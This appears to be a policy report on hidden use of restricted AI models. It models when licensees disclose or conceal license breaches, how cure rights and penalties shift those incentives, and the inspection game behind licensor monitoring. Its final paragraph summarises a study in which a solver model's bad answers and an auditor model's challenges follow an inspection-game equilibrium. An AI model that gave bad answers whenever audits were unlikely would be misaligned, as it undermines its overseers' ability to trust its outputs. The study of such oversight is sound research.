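# Hidden Use of Restricted AI Models: Licensee Incentives, Licensor Monitoring and Transparency

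## Model licenses, breaches and the right to correct them

A model license is a contract in which the developer of an AI model (the licensor) permits someone else (the licensee) to use it. The license usually sets conditions, which may limit who can use the model, for what, in which countries, at what scale or under what name. A model with such limits is a restricted model. A licensee that uses the model outside the terms commits a breach. Sometimes it can correct the breach, which lawyers call a cure, and keep its permission. Otherwise it faces termination, the end of the permission.

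Hidden use begins when a licensee breaches its license and does not disclose the breach. Anyone who wants to know which AI models a product uses relies heavily on licensees' disclosures, and a licensee's willingness to disclose a breach depends largely on whether it can correct it. A company may lose little by admitting a breach it can correct, but may lose access to the model altogether if it has no chance to do so. The licensor may gain so little from monitoring that it never checks for breaches. Evidence on how far these incentives explain what licensees and licensors actually do is patchy.

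*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licenses, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let users do nearly anything. Another 17.8%, including Meta's Llama models, have custom licenses with rules on use, and Google's Gemma models (3.4%) have a separate use policy. Restricted models therefore make up roughly a fifth of the group. Models offered only as an online service usually come with restrictions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) observes that every major developer of generative AI attaches restrictive terms.

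### What the licensor owns and what it can see

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) is an early argument for putting ethical limits into AI licenses. According to the paper, a license needs at least a licensor with exclusive legal rights over the asset, a licensee, a description of the intellectual property, and the restrictions. If the licensee breaks a restriction, the licensor can sue for breach of contract, infringement of its intellectual property, or both.

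That list depends on the licensor having exclusive rights, which Henderson and Lemley, both trained in law, doubt. They think copyright probably covers neither a model's outputs nor its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. If they are right, the infringement claim fails. The licensor could still rely on contract law, but courts in some jurisdictions refuse to enforce a contract term against copying something that copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so someone who finds a model's outputs on the web and trains a rival model on them isn't bound by the license. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had tried to enforce its terms through damages or an injunction, though some had suspended accounts. A breach therefore means a departure from the terms as written, and a licensee may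 reasonably be unsure whether a court would enforce them.

The licensor's practical power depends mostly on where the model runs. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's. Customers send requests to those servers over the internet, so the host can log or refuse any request, or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone who accepts the terms can download the weights and run them on their own hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such a release is irreversible. Platforms can take down the copies they host, but nobody can recall the copies on other people's machines, and the developer can't make users install a fix.

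Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for Llama says that after a download, Meta has no access to the products that others build, or to users' inputs and outputs unless users send or publish them. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), tells its clients that a company running an open-weight model itself takes over monitoring usage. As a result, only the company that might be in breach has the usage logs.

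In an intermediate arrangement, a cloud company runs an open-weight model for its customers, so logs exist but the developer doesn't hold them. Databricks' *Terms of Use Kimi Moonshot Models*, for instance, let Databricks suspend a customer's access immediately. A host sees the requests and the name on the account, but it doesn't automatically see who owns the customer. Anthropic reported in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from regions it bars, including China, continued to access its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

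### The kinds of restriction

Most people think first of prohibited uses when they think of license restrictions. Meta forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, and gives the example of an electric company that wants help managing the city of Burlington's grid. The same company may use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid. Whether a use is prohibited therefore depends on the task, which an outsider can rarely observe.

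Other limits depend on a company's size. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta may refuse. Under the license on the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of Kimi K3 if its corporate group took in more than 20 million US dollars over any 12 consecutive months.

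A licensor may also exclude users by territory or ownership. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Anthropic excludes any company more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the company itself operates.

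Attribution duties are milder. A company that builds a product on Llama must display the words "Built with Llama" prominently on a related page. Moonshot AI requires the name "Kimi K3" on the user interface of commercial products with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue.

Finally, a developer may forbid customers to train other models on its model's outputs. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that OpenAI does so where the new model would compete with its own. Meta had a broader ban for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Since Llama 3.1, it has allowed such training, but if the resulting model is distributed, its name must begin with "Llama".

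These rules depend on the version of a model and how a company gets access to it. The Kimi K3 license does not ban training on outputs, but a Databricks customer who uses Kimi models may not train a competing model on their outputs. Moonshot AI waives its threshold and attribution rules for internal use and for use through its certified partners. Finding Kimi K3 inside an unlabeled product therefore does not prove a breach, because the product may be too small for the attribution rule to apply, or its maker may buy access from a certified partner.

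### Why some breaches have no cure

A licensee cures a breach by doing late, or properly, what it should have done before. UC Berkeley's *Notice & Opportunity to Cure Unauthorized Use*, a guide to license drafting, calls this "essentially replacement performance." A missing attribution is easy to cure. One of Meta's examples of compliance is an "about" page that mentions "Built with Llama" in its first few sentences. A company that forgot the line can add it, along with a copy of the license.

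A breach may be incurable for three quite different reasons, and they have different consequences for what a licensee can do.

A license or statute may give the licensee no right to correct a breach. Meta may terminate the Llama 4 license for breach of any term, with no grace period. Under those terms, a company could lose its license even for forgetting to display "Built with Llama". Meta would probably accept a quick fix, but the licensee would be relying on Meta's goodwill. A California statute, in the 2024 text reproduced in *The Law of Stop* (2026), requires developers to revoke certain licenses within 96 hours of discovering a violation.

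Even a written right to cure doesn't always guarantee a chance to correct a breach. Courts have disagreed about this in franchise law, where disputes over termination are older. Lathrop GPM's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Allows Immediate Termination of Franchisee* describes a 2009 case in which a franchisee had diverted business to a competitor in bad faith. The contract gave the franchisee a period to cure, but the court allowed immediate termination because the breach went to the essence of the contract and had irreparably damaged trust between the parties. In *CorpCar v. Carey* (2024), a licensor of a car-service brand ended a franchise after a verdict against the franchisee over a racially hostile workplace, and the trial court held the breach incurable as a matter of law. According to the summary in Midpage's *CorpCar Services Houston, Ltd. v. Carey*, the District of Columbia Court of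 Appeals held instead that the incurable-breach doctrine doesn't apply where the contract expressly grants a right to cure, and it left a jury to decide whether the licensor had given a real opportunity to do so.

Haynes Boone's *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* explains that England's Court of Appeal has taken a practical approach to whether a breach can be remedied. Even a breach serious enough to justify ending the contract may be remediable, but generally only if the party at fault can fix it within the cure period. In the case discussed, that period was ten business days from notice.

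None of these disputes involved AI. But if bad faith can forfeit a right to cure, as the Pennsylvania reasoning suggests, a licensee that conceals a small breach for a year may lose the right to correct it.

**Excluded status.** Some users are excluded from a license because of their location, ownership or size. A company in Paris that builds a product on a multimodal Llama 4 model can display every notice correctly and still have no rights to the model. Meta never granted it a license, so it isn't strictly a licensee in breach, but it has the same reasons to keep quiet. Some statuses can change. A company can move its principal place of business, or a Chinese parent can sell down its stake, though few would do either for access to one model. Meta's 700-million-user test is stricter because it is based on a single month in the past. A company that was too large at the release of Llama 4 remains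 outside the license however far it shrinks. It can only gain rights by asking Meta, and if it already uses the model, asking may mean admitting that.

Some breaches can't be undone. A deployment in a forbidden setting may already have injured someone. A company that passed on weights it had no right to share can't retrieve them, any more than a developer can recall an open release. A company that trained a model on forbidden outputs could delete it and train another without them, but correcting the breach this way may cost as much as the original model did.

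A breach may be impossible to repair, the license may give no right to correct it, or both. A forgotten attribution is easy to fix, for example, but the Llama 4 license gives the licensee no right to fix it. Another license could allow thirty days to cure a breach that cannot be repaired.

### Three questions for licensors

Contractor and colleagues advise licensors to consider how to detect violations, what consequences violations may have, and which means of enforcement are available.

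They point out that unauthorized use is easier to detect for some kinds of property than for others. The owner of a photograph can find copies of it online, while the owner of a spelling-correction program would struggle to tell that a stranger's software contains it. A language model behind someone else's interface looks more like the spelling corrector. Where detection is hard, they suggest that the licensor write annual audits or periodic usage reports into the contract.

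Breaches range from inadvertent slips, which a simple notice may correct, to what they call catastrophic breaches, such as exposing the licensor's source code. They advise working through this range before drafting and identifying a way to cure each type of breach. A breach of an attribution duty is easy to cure, and the obvious cure for exceeding a revenue threshold is a paid license. If a license excludes certain owners, the licensor can offer little except time to wind down. Drafting can also change which breaches are curable. When Meta replaced its ban on training models on Llama outputs with a naming rule, a violation that might have required scrapping a model became one that renaming the model could largely fix.

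A licensor that hosts its model can cut off access after a breach, while one that releases the weights must rely on the threat of a lawsuit. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) observes that open-source licenses also tend to rely on enforcement after the fact. Contractor and colleagues expect the threat to prevent many breaches without a lawsuit, because corporate lawyers review license terms before their companies adopt a tool and avoid expensive litigation. That is plausible for a large firm choosing its next model, but less reassuring for a firm already in breach. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright also weaken the threat.

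### Disclosure to whom, and silence of what kind

A licensee can disclose its use of a model to the licensor, its customers, a regulator or the public, and disclosure to one need not reach the others. A large hosting business that signs the separate agreement for Kimi K3 tells Moonshot AI about its use, but its customers may learn nothing from that agreement. Anyone who reads a page with a "Built with Llama" notice, including Meta, can learn of the use. Self-reporting, in which a licensee admits its own breach before anyone finds it, usually means disclosure to the licensor, and the two may settle the matter privately. That could restore the license without changing the public record. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a similar shift among developers, with voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly leading them to disclose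 information privately.

Licensees who conceal their use of a model take deliberate steps to keep others from learning of it, such as removing the notices that identify the model. Others may fail to disclose their use through oversight, and some don't know that they have anything to disclose. A model's origin and licensing history aren't always obvious, and Cooley urges companies to trace both for any model that someone else has modified or passed on.

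Even a careful reader can be unsure what the terms cover. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post to a mailing list on open-source licenses, asked whether the attribution clause in the earlier Kimi K2 license covered someone who only used Kimi to clean a dataset for training another model. He also asked how to count monthly users when the license allows sublicensing. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, records that K2 required only attribution from large businesses, whereas K3 added the separate agreement for large hosts. A host that swapped K2 for K3 without rereading the license could therefore have breached it without intending to hide anything. The subsidiaries that Anthropic complained of are harder to classify, because a subsidiary abroad may exist to get around a regional ban or for ordinary business reasons.

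There is little direct evidence of how often any of this happens. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and the use of models after release was among the most opaque topics. Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organizations and found limited progress outside the leading firms in reporting incidents and policy violations. It concluded that the prevalence of misuse remains unknown, except for child sexual abuse material. Both studies measure what developers publish, which can't include uses of open-weight models that the developers don't see. Lawsuits might have revealed some of the facts, but they had hardly begun when Henderson and Lemley looked.

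Any argument about whether hidden use is widespread therefore has to rely on indirect evidence: economic theory, experiments on self-reporting, the history of other enforcement regimes, the wording of licenses and statutes, technical tests that try to identify a model from its behavior, audits of public records, and reported cases. Reported cases need particular care because they exclude licensees that successfully hid their use.

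## The licensee's choice between disclosing and hiding a breach

A licensee that knows it has breached its license can tell the licensor, hide the breach and carry on, or quietly stop. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1990s, mainly for polluters and other violators of public law. In their models, violators report themselves when they expect to fare better by reporting than by staying silent. How much a right to cure encourages disclosure therefore depends on how the licensor treats licensees that stay silent until it discovers the breach.

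### A model of the choice

The model below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. The units could be millions of dollars, though only the proportions matter.

Let V be the value of the license, meaning what the licensee would lose by giving up the model, and let k be the cost of curing the breach. Hiding the breach has a cost h, such as the work of removing notices that identify the model. The licensor discovers a hidden breach with probability p. If it does, it terminates the license, and the licensee also bears an extra penalty S, which includes damages, legal fees and lost business.

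Hiding therefore costs h + p(V + S) on average. The licensee pays h whatever happens and loses V + S only if the licensor finds out. Disclosure costs V if there is no right to cure, because the licensor then terminates the license, and k if there is one. Writing D for the cost of disclosure, hiding is cheaper as long as

p < (D − h) / (V + S).

Suppose V = 10, k = 1, h = 0.5 and S = 2. Without a cure, disclosure costs 10 and hiding costs 0.5 + 12p, so hiding costs less if the chance of discovery is below 9.5/12, or about 79%. With a cure, disclosure costs only 1, and the threshold falls to 0.5/12, or about 4%. If a licensor discovers one hidden breach in ten, its licensees would therefore disclose breaches only if it offered a cure.

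The licensor could instead try to get the same result by raising the penalty for hiding. To bring the threshold down to 4% without a cure, S would have to be 218, almost 22 times the value of the license.

A cure does little to encourage disclosure unless it favors licensees that come forward. The calculation so far assumes that only those licensees can use it. If the licensor offers the same cure, with no extra penalty, to licensees whose breaches it discovers, hiding costs 0.5 + p, because a licensee that hides pays for the cure only if the licensor finds the breach. The threshold then rises from 4% to 50%. The only remaining reason to disclose is to save the cost of hiding, so a licensee that can hide for free should always wait.

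| Rule | Cost of disclosing | Loss if the licensor discovers the breach | Hiding pays up to a discovery chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cure | 10 | 12 | 79% |
| No right to cure, but the licensor forgives half of those who disclose | 5.5 | 12 | 42% |
| Cure only for those who come forward | 1 | 12 | 4% |
| Cure also after discovery, plus the extra penalty | 1 | 3 | 17% |
| Cure also after discovery, no extra penalty | 1 | 1 | 50% |

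Some clauses start the cure period when the licensor sends a notice, like the ten-business-day clause in the English case above. Such a clause protects a licensee that the licensor has already found, and it belongs in the bottom row if the late licensee pays nothing extra. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a different rule in its 1995 Audit Policy, which waives part of the penalty for firms that report their own violations. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) describes the policy as requiring a firm to report within 21 days of finding the violation and before the agency has announced an inspection.

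The second row is closer to Meta's position, since Meta may terminate the Llama 4 license for any breach but doesn't have to. If a licensee expects to be forgiven half the time, and the repair costs 1 when it is forgiven, its expected cost is 5.5. The chance of forgiveness lowers the expected cost, but by far less than a written right to fix the breach would.

A small company may have more reason to hide a breach than the table suggests. If the license is worth 10 and the company owns nothing else, it can't pay an extra penalty, so without a cure, hiding is the better choice up to a 95% chance of being caught. A cautious company would disclose at a lower chance, because it would accept a larger certain loss to avoid a gamble.

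The real chance of discovery may be below the lowest threshold in the table. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports a lack of viable methods for tracing where models and their outputs come from. At a 2% chance of discovery, hiding costs 0.74, so the licensee in this example hides despite the cure.

### Why a discount for self-reporting can work

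*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models the choice between reporting and hiding a violation in general. In the model, an authority examines people at random, with probability p, and fines each violator it finds an amount s. A violator can instead report the act, pay a smaller fine r and escape examination. Violators report if r is no more than ps, the expected fine for keeping quiet. If s is 12 and p is 25%, they report for any r up to 3.

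The authority can get these reports without weakening deterrence. If it sets r at 3, a violation costs as much on average as it did before, so the same people commit violations. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who report. Kaplow and Shavell prove that this works for any positive level of enforcement. In their best scheme, the fine for silence is as high as possible and every violator reports, so nobody pays that fine.

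Strict termination leaves no room for such a discount. If termination is the only sanction, a licensee loses V whether it reports the breach or the licensor discovers it, so reporting makes sense only if discovery is certain. A licensor can't partly terminate a license, so to offer a discount it needs a smaller sanction, such as a fee or a short suspension.

One discount won't suit every licensee. In *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, Innes (2000) concluded that when some violators are easier to find than others, the best regime gets reports only from those at high enough risk of being caught. A licensor that offers both hosted and open-weight versions of a model could face this mix. A customer whose requests pass through the licensor's servers may have a 30% chance of discovery and choose to report and cure the breach,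 while a company that runs the weights on its own machines has a 1% chance and keeps quiet. Self-reports would then misrepresent where breaches happen.

The model above also treats the cost of hiding as fixed, but a licensee can spend more to hide better. Malik (1990) showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one, because offenders spend money to avoid detection. Suppose there is no cure, the chance of discovery is 40%, and the licensor raises S from 2 to 20. Hiding now costs 12.5, so the licensee should disclose and lose 10. But if it can halve the chance of discovery for less than 3.5, it will pay to do so and stay silent, and the higher penalty will have increased concealment without leading to disclosure.

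A lower penalty for licensees that report their own breaches, by contrast, encourages disclosure. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, found that violators who report don't spend on avoiding detection, so an authority can sometimes achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement. For AI models, disclosure could also benefit people outside the license, because a company that strips out identifying notices to deceive its licensor also hides the model from its customers and from researchers.

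### Quietly stopping

A company can end many breaches without telling anyone, for example by adding a missing notice or moving a forbidden task to a different model.

Let q be the cost of stopping, including the value of any use the licensee gives up. Let t be the chance that the licensor later learns of the past breach, perhaps from an archived web page or a former employee, and imposes the full loss of V + S. Quietly stopping then costs q + t(V + S). Stopping quietly is the best choice when this total is less than both the cost of hiding, h + p(V + S), and the cost of disclosure.

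Suppose a missing attribution costs 0.8 to fix quietly and 1 to cure openly, since an open cure also takes some of the lawyers' time. If the quiet fix leaves no trace, it is cheaper than disclosure, with or without a right to cure, and cheaper than hiding the breach without fixing it whenever the chance of discovery is above 2.5%. If the fix does leave a trace and the licensee has a right to cure, even a 1.7% chance that the old breach will surface makes disclosure cheaper. Without a right to cure, that chance would have to exceed 77%.

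Ending a breach is more expensive for some licensees than for others. A company in Paris that uses a multimodal Llama 4 model can comply only by giving up the model, and it would lose about as much by doing that as by disclosing the breach without a cure. It will prefer to hide the breach unless discovery is very likely.

In Stafford's model of environmental enforcement, a facility that finds a leak can repair it and either tell the regulator or keep quiet. Inspectors can't detect a leak once it has been repaired, so facilities with good records never disclose if disclosure carries any fine. Only facilities with bad records have a reason to disclose, because the regulator may reward them with fewer inspections. Stafford contrasts this with a 1996 model by Anthony Heyes, in which a polluter can't clean up covertly, so a lower fine for self-reporting increases both disclosure and cleanup.

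Whether a quiet fix is good enough depends on the purpose of disclosure. In Innes (1999), *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, disclosure is valuable because it leads to cleanup. Firms that report always clean up when cleanup is worthwhile, whereas firms that keep quiet clean up only if the authority catches them. The authority can also threaten silent firms with stiffer penalties at no cost, which lets it spend less on enforcement. A licensor that mainly wants its terms respected might accept a quiet fix for the same reason that Innes values cleanup, but a quiet fix doesn't help someone trying to learn which models hospitals or banks have used.

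Innes's *Self-Policing and Optimal Law Enforcement When Violator Remediation is Valuable* (1999) also found that firms may take less care to avoid harm because they can remedy it later. By Stafford's account, the paper counts voluntary cleanup as self-policing even without disclosure. Licensees could likewise take less care to avoid a breach if curing it costs little.

### From public law to private contracts

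All these models concern a public authority. In the 1991 working version of their paper, Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the analysis also applies to private contracts, and give the example of an employer that treats workers who admit to drug use or theft more leniently than those it catches. In *Enforcement of private food standards*, Sheldon (2024) extends the analysis to standards that private bodies set and outside certifiers enforce. Sheldon concludes that self-reporting lowers enforcement costs and encourages firms to fix problems, but notes that empirical analysis of compliance is lacking.

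The licensee's comparison between disclosing and hiding a breach carries over easily, because a loss affects the licensee the same way whoever imposes it. The claims about what the enforcer should do are less certain to carry over.

Kaplow and Shavell assume an authority that wants to maximize social welfare and keeps to the penalties it has announced. A licensor wants to make money, so after a disclosure it may demand a higher price or drop a customer that has become a competitor. A licensee will therefore discount any promise of leniency that isn't in the contract.

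Their authority can also set the fine for silence as high as the violator's wealth. Courts in the United States and England generally won't enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, so a licensor can't simply write S = 218 into a license. It can't count on infringement damages either, given Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright.

In models of self-reporting, a public authority that accepts a report and a fine usually settles the matter, but a licensor can settle only its own claims. A hospital supplier that admits a prohibited use to the licensor might still face reactions from its customers and a regulator, and the expected harm from disclosure should include these. A confidential settlement with the licensor reduces that harm.

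The licensor may also save less from self-reports than the authority does. Kaplow and Shavell point out that reports save little where police watch for violations from the roadside, because the officers have to be there anyway. A host that automatically scans every request is in a similar position. Reports also take time to process. If an examination costs 100 dollars and the licensor examines 5% of licensees, each report saves it 5 dollars on average. If a report costs 10 dollars to handle, each one adds an average of 9.50 dollars in handling costs, because without self-reporting the licensor would have handled only the 5% of cases it found. For missing notices and other small breaches, a licensor might reasonably prefer licensees to fix the problem quietly rather than send it many reports.

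### The case for strict termination

A licensor has good reasons to be strict. A company considering a breach of its license weighs the gain against the loss, and a chance to cure the breach reduces the loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, explain why penalties must rise as detection becomes less likely. If a violation does 1,000 dollars of harm and the authority catches one violator in four, the fine must be 4,000 dollars for the expected penalty to equal the harm. A licensor that discovers few breaches also needs a heavy sanction, and termination may be the heaviest it has.

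In the model, letting a licensee cure a breach weakens deterrence. At a 20% chance of discovery, a licensee under strict termination would hide a breach, at an expected cost of 2.9. If it can disclose and cure the breach, the cost falls to 1. If the cure remains available after discovery, it can wait, and the cost falls to 0.7. A company that stands to gain 2 from a breach would therefore comply under strict termination but breach under either kind of cure. With a cure available after discovery, it could use the AI model outside its licence terms for years and cure the breach only when the licensor found out.

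This objection is strongest where discovery is likely. At a 5% chance of discovery, a breach costs 1.1 under strict termination and 1 with a cure for those who come forward, so offering the cure weakens deterrence very little. Strict terms may still deter a company that overestimates its chance of discovery, or whose lawyers insist on following the contract as written. They do little to deter a company that has worked out how rarely anyone checks.

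Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to charge the licensee a fee for curing a breach it discloses. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the licensor could add a fee of just under 1.9 to the repair cost of 1, and disclosing would still cost the licensee slightly less than hiding. A breach would then cost almost as much as it does under strict termination. But to set the fee, the licensor has to know roughly how likely discovery is, which varies by licensee.

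A simpler approach is to make the licensee hand over what it gained. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA can waive the punitive part of a fine, but not the part that reflects money saved by breaking the rules. Friesen (2000), in *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing*, gives the example of GTE, a telephone company that disclosed 600 violations. The agency waived $2.38 million in penalties and collected $52,264, the amount GTE had saved. An AI licensor could likewise charge a hosting business for the months it operated without the required agreement, though the gain from leaving out a notice would be harder to price.

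If the gain is 2 and the licensor recovers it from every breach it learns of, disclosure costs 3 in total, so a licensee that breaches on purpose and then discloses ends up 1 worse off than if it had complied. But disclosure also becomes less attractive, and hiding is now the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is below about 18%, up from 4%. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, notes the same limit in the EPA's policy, which benefits firms most when their gain is a small part of the fine. A licensee that stops the breach without disclosing it also keeps its gain. Recovering gains therefore works better for breaches that earn the licensee little than for the profitable ones that a licensor probably cares about most.

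A licensor could instead allow a cure only for a first breach. The EPA excludes a violation if the same or a closely related one occurred at the facility within the past three years, or at the parent organization's other facilities within the past five. Such a limit stops a licensee from repeatedly breaching and curing. But after the first cure, the licensee again faces strict termination, and in the example it would hide a second breach unless discovery were at least 79% likely. It may also be reluctant to use its only cure on a trivial breach.

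Neither limit solves a problem that appears in Stafford's 2008 model. Regulators in the model inspect facilities with bad records more often than those with good records (25% versus 5% in the worked example). Each facility decides whether to pay for pollution control and, separately, whether to look for accidental violations such as leaks. The reduced fine applies only to accidental violations. But a facility with a bad record that discloses a leak has an 80% chance of regaining its good standing, provided inspectors haven't caught it polluting deliberately, while a clean inspection gives it only a 20% chance.

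Some facilities with good records had been paying for pollution control because they feared being moved into the group that is inspected more strictly. Now that disclosing a violation offers an easy way back, they stop paying. Self-policing has replaced deliberate compliance, even though the policy gives no leniency for deliberate violations. This wouldn't change if the regulator recovered the money a facility saved by not fixing the leak, because the facility's real reward is the lighter inspection that follows disclosure.

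The opposite can also happen. Some facilities with bad records begin to control pollution as well as look for leaks, since a disclosure helps them only if inspectors don't find a deliberate violation. Stafford finds that each effect occurs over a fairly small range of costs. Nobody has data on how many firms fall within those ranges, so the overall effect on compliance is unknown.

An AI licensee could exploit a similar scheme by reporting a missing notice to look trustworthy while using the model for a prohibited purpose. The licensor can prevent this by checking the licensee as closely as before, even after the licensee cures the breach and regains its license. The licensor would then lose some of the savings that Kaplow and Shavell expect from self-reporting, because the authority in their scheme saves money by not examining those who report. That loss seems worth accepting when one licensee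 can breach several terms at once.

### Licensees that avoid checking

The discussion so far covers licensees that know about their breach, but some don't. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that people who don't understand what they have done can't report it, and that inducing them to find out may cost more than it saves.

Some companies prefer not to know about their own violations. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) describe how the brewer Coors conducted a costly review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that the state would never otherwise have known about.

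Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary fines give firms too little reason to investigate themselves, because an investigation makes it easier for the regulator to find the problem. Suppose an unfixed problem does harm worth 100, and the regulator would find it half the time if the firm has investigated but only a fifth of the time if it hasn't. A fine of 200 gives an informed firm the right incentive, since it expects to pay 100, equal to the harm, if it leaves the problem alone. A firm that never looks expects to pay only 40. If the repair costs 60, the firm is better off not looking, even though finding and fixing the problem would gain society 40 minus the cost of the investigation.

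The same thing can happen under a license. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is in breach, and a one-in-ten chance that the licensor would discover a breach. With V + S at 12, it expects to lose 0.24 if it doesn't check. If it checks and hides any breach it finds, it expects to lose 0.34 plus the cost of the check. A right to cure reduces the 0.34 to 0.2, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.04. If the company can fix a breach quietly, that limit rises to 0.08. A company with hundreds of software components could easily spend more than that tracing its models, so it might not check. It wouldn't strictly be concealing anything, but the licensor and the public would know no more than if it were.

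Friesen's analysis of the EPA's policy suggests that leniency alone won't get firms to police themselves, because they have no incentive to audit themselves unless they face a credible threat of inspection. Self-policing reduces the number of inspections an agency needs, but encouraging it isn't worth the cost when inspections are expensive compared with the harm that violations do.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for firms that didn't investigate. In the example above, if that fine were 500, a firm that never looked would expect to pay 100, the same as one that looked and did nothing. A regulator usually can't see how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging by how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it, and what it did to correct it. A licensor can do better because it writes the contract. It could require a yearly record of which models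 run in which products, similar to the usage reports that Contractor and colleagues recommend, and reserve its harshest terms for licensees that never kept one.

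## The licensor's choice whether to monitor

The disclosure model in the previous section treated the chance of discovery as fixed, but the licensor largely decides it. A licensor spends more on looking for breaches when it expects to find more, and licensees breach more readily when they expect nobody to look. Game theorists have studied this mutual dependence since the 1960s as the inspection game. Its best-known result is that a heavier penalty reduces inspections in equilibrium but leaves the number of breaches unchanged, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to enforce a license with harsh terms.

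### The inspection game

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the standard version for citizens and police. It carries over to a license as follows. A breach gains the licensee b, but costs it P if the licensor inspects. An inspection costs the licensor m, and catching a breach is worth g. The penalty is larger than the gain from a breach, and a catch is worth more than an inspection costs. With b = 2, P = 10, m = 0.5 and g = 2.5, the payoffs are:

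| | Licensor inspects | Licensor doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee breaches | Licensee −8, licensor +2 | Licensee +2, licensor 0 |
| Licensee complies | Licensee 0, licensor −0.5 | Both 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the licensor always inspects, the licensee complies. Inspections then waste money, so the licensor stops, and the licensee starts to breach, which gives the licensor a reason to inspect again. The only equilibrium is mixed. Each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options.

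Let x be the probability of a breach and y the probability of an inspection. A breach earns the licensee b − yP on average and compliance earns it nothing, so the licensee is indifferent when y = b/P, which is 20% here. An inspection earns the licensor xg − m on average, so the licensor is indifferent when x = m/g, which is also 20%. If there are many licensees, x can stand for the share in breach.

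The penalty doesn't appear in the formula for the breach rate. If P doubles to 20, the inspection rate halves to 10% and the breach rate stays at 20%. Licensees may breach less at first, but inspections then catch too few breaches to justify their cost, so the licensor cuts them until a breach is as attractive as before. Ishikawa and Fontanari credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with explaining why people wrongly expect higher penalties to reduce violations. People treat the chance of getting caught as fixed, when an opponent chooses it in response to what they do.

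In this game, breaches fall only if the licensor's payoffs change. Halving the cost of an inspection brings the breach rate down to 10%, as does doubling the value of a catch. A penalty can also help if the licensor receives it. Suppose the licensor collects 2.5 in damages from every licensee it catches, on top of the existing penalty. P rises to 12.5 and g to 5, so the breach rate falls to 10%. Termination doesn't lower the breach rate, because the licensee loses the model but the licensor receives nothing.

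Inspections can also miss problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. If an inspection in the license game finds a breach only with probability d, the inspection rate becomes b/(dP) and the breach rate m/(dg). At d = 50%, both rates are 40%. At d = 20%, the licensor only breaks even on an inspection if every licensee is in breach. A licensor whose tests rarely detect its own model therefore has little reason to run them.

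### How seriously to take the penalty paradox

The equilibrium assumes that both sides calculate perfectly. Ishikawa and Fontanari instead simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy peers who did better. Chance eventually led everyone to behave the same way. Crime was more likely to die out when the penalty was either high or barely above the gain from crime, and least likely when it was moderate.

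The penalty again made no difference when inspectors were very rare compared with citizens, which is probably the closest case to a few developers with thousands of licensees. The outcome then depended on the initial crime rate. If that rate was below the equivalent of m/g, inspectors did worse by inspecting than by not inspecting, so they stopped, and every citizen became a criminal. The simulated citizens only imitate and never try anything new, so this is a poor forecast for real companies. It does show how a low breach rate can lead a licensor to abandon the monitoring that kept the rate low. Laboratory subjects also respond to penalties more than the equilibrium implies, as the next section describes.

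*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game to AI oversight. A solver model answers questions, and an auditor model decides whether to challenge the answers. A larger penalty for bad answers lowers the equilibrium rate of audits, while the rate of bad answers depends only on the auditor's payoffs. As a remedy, the paper proposes to keep adjusting the rewards during training.

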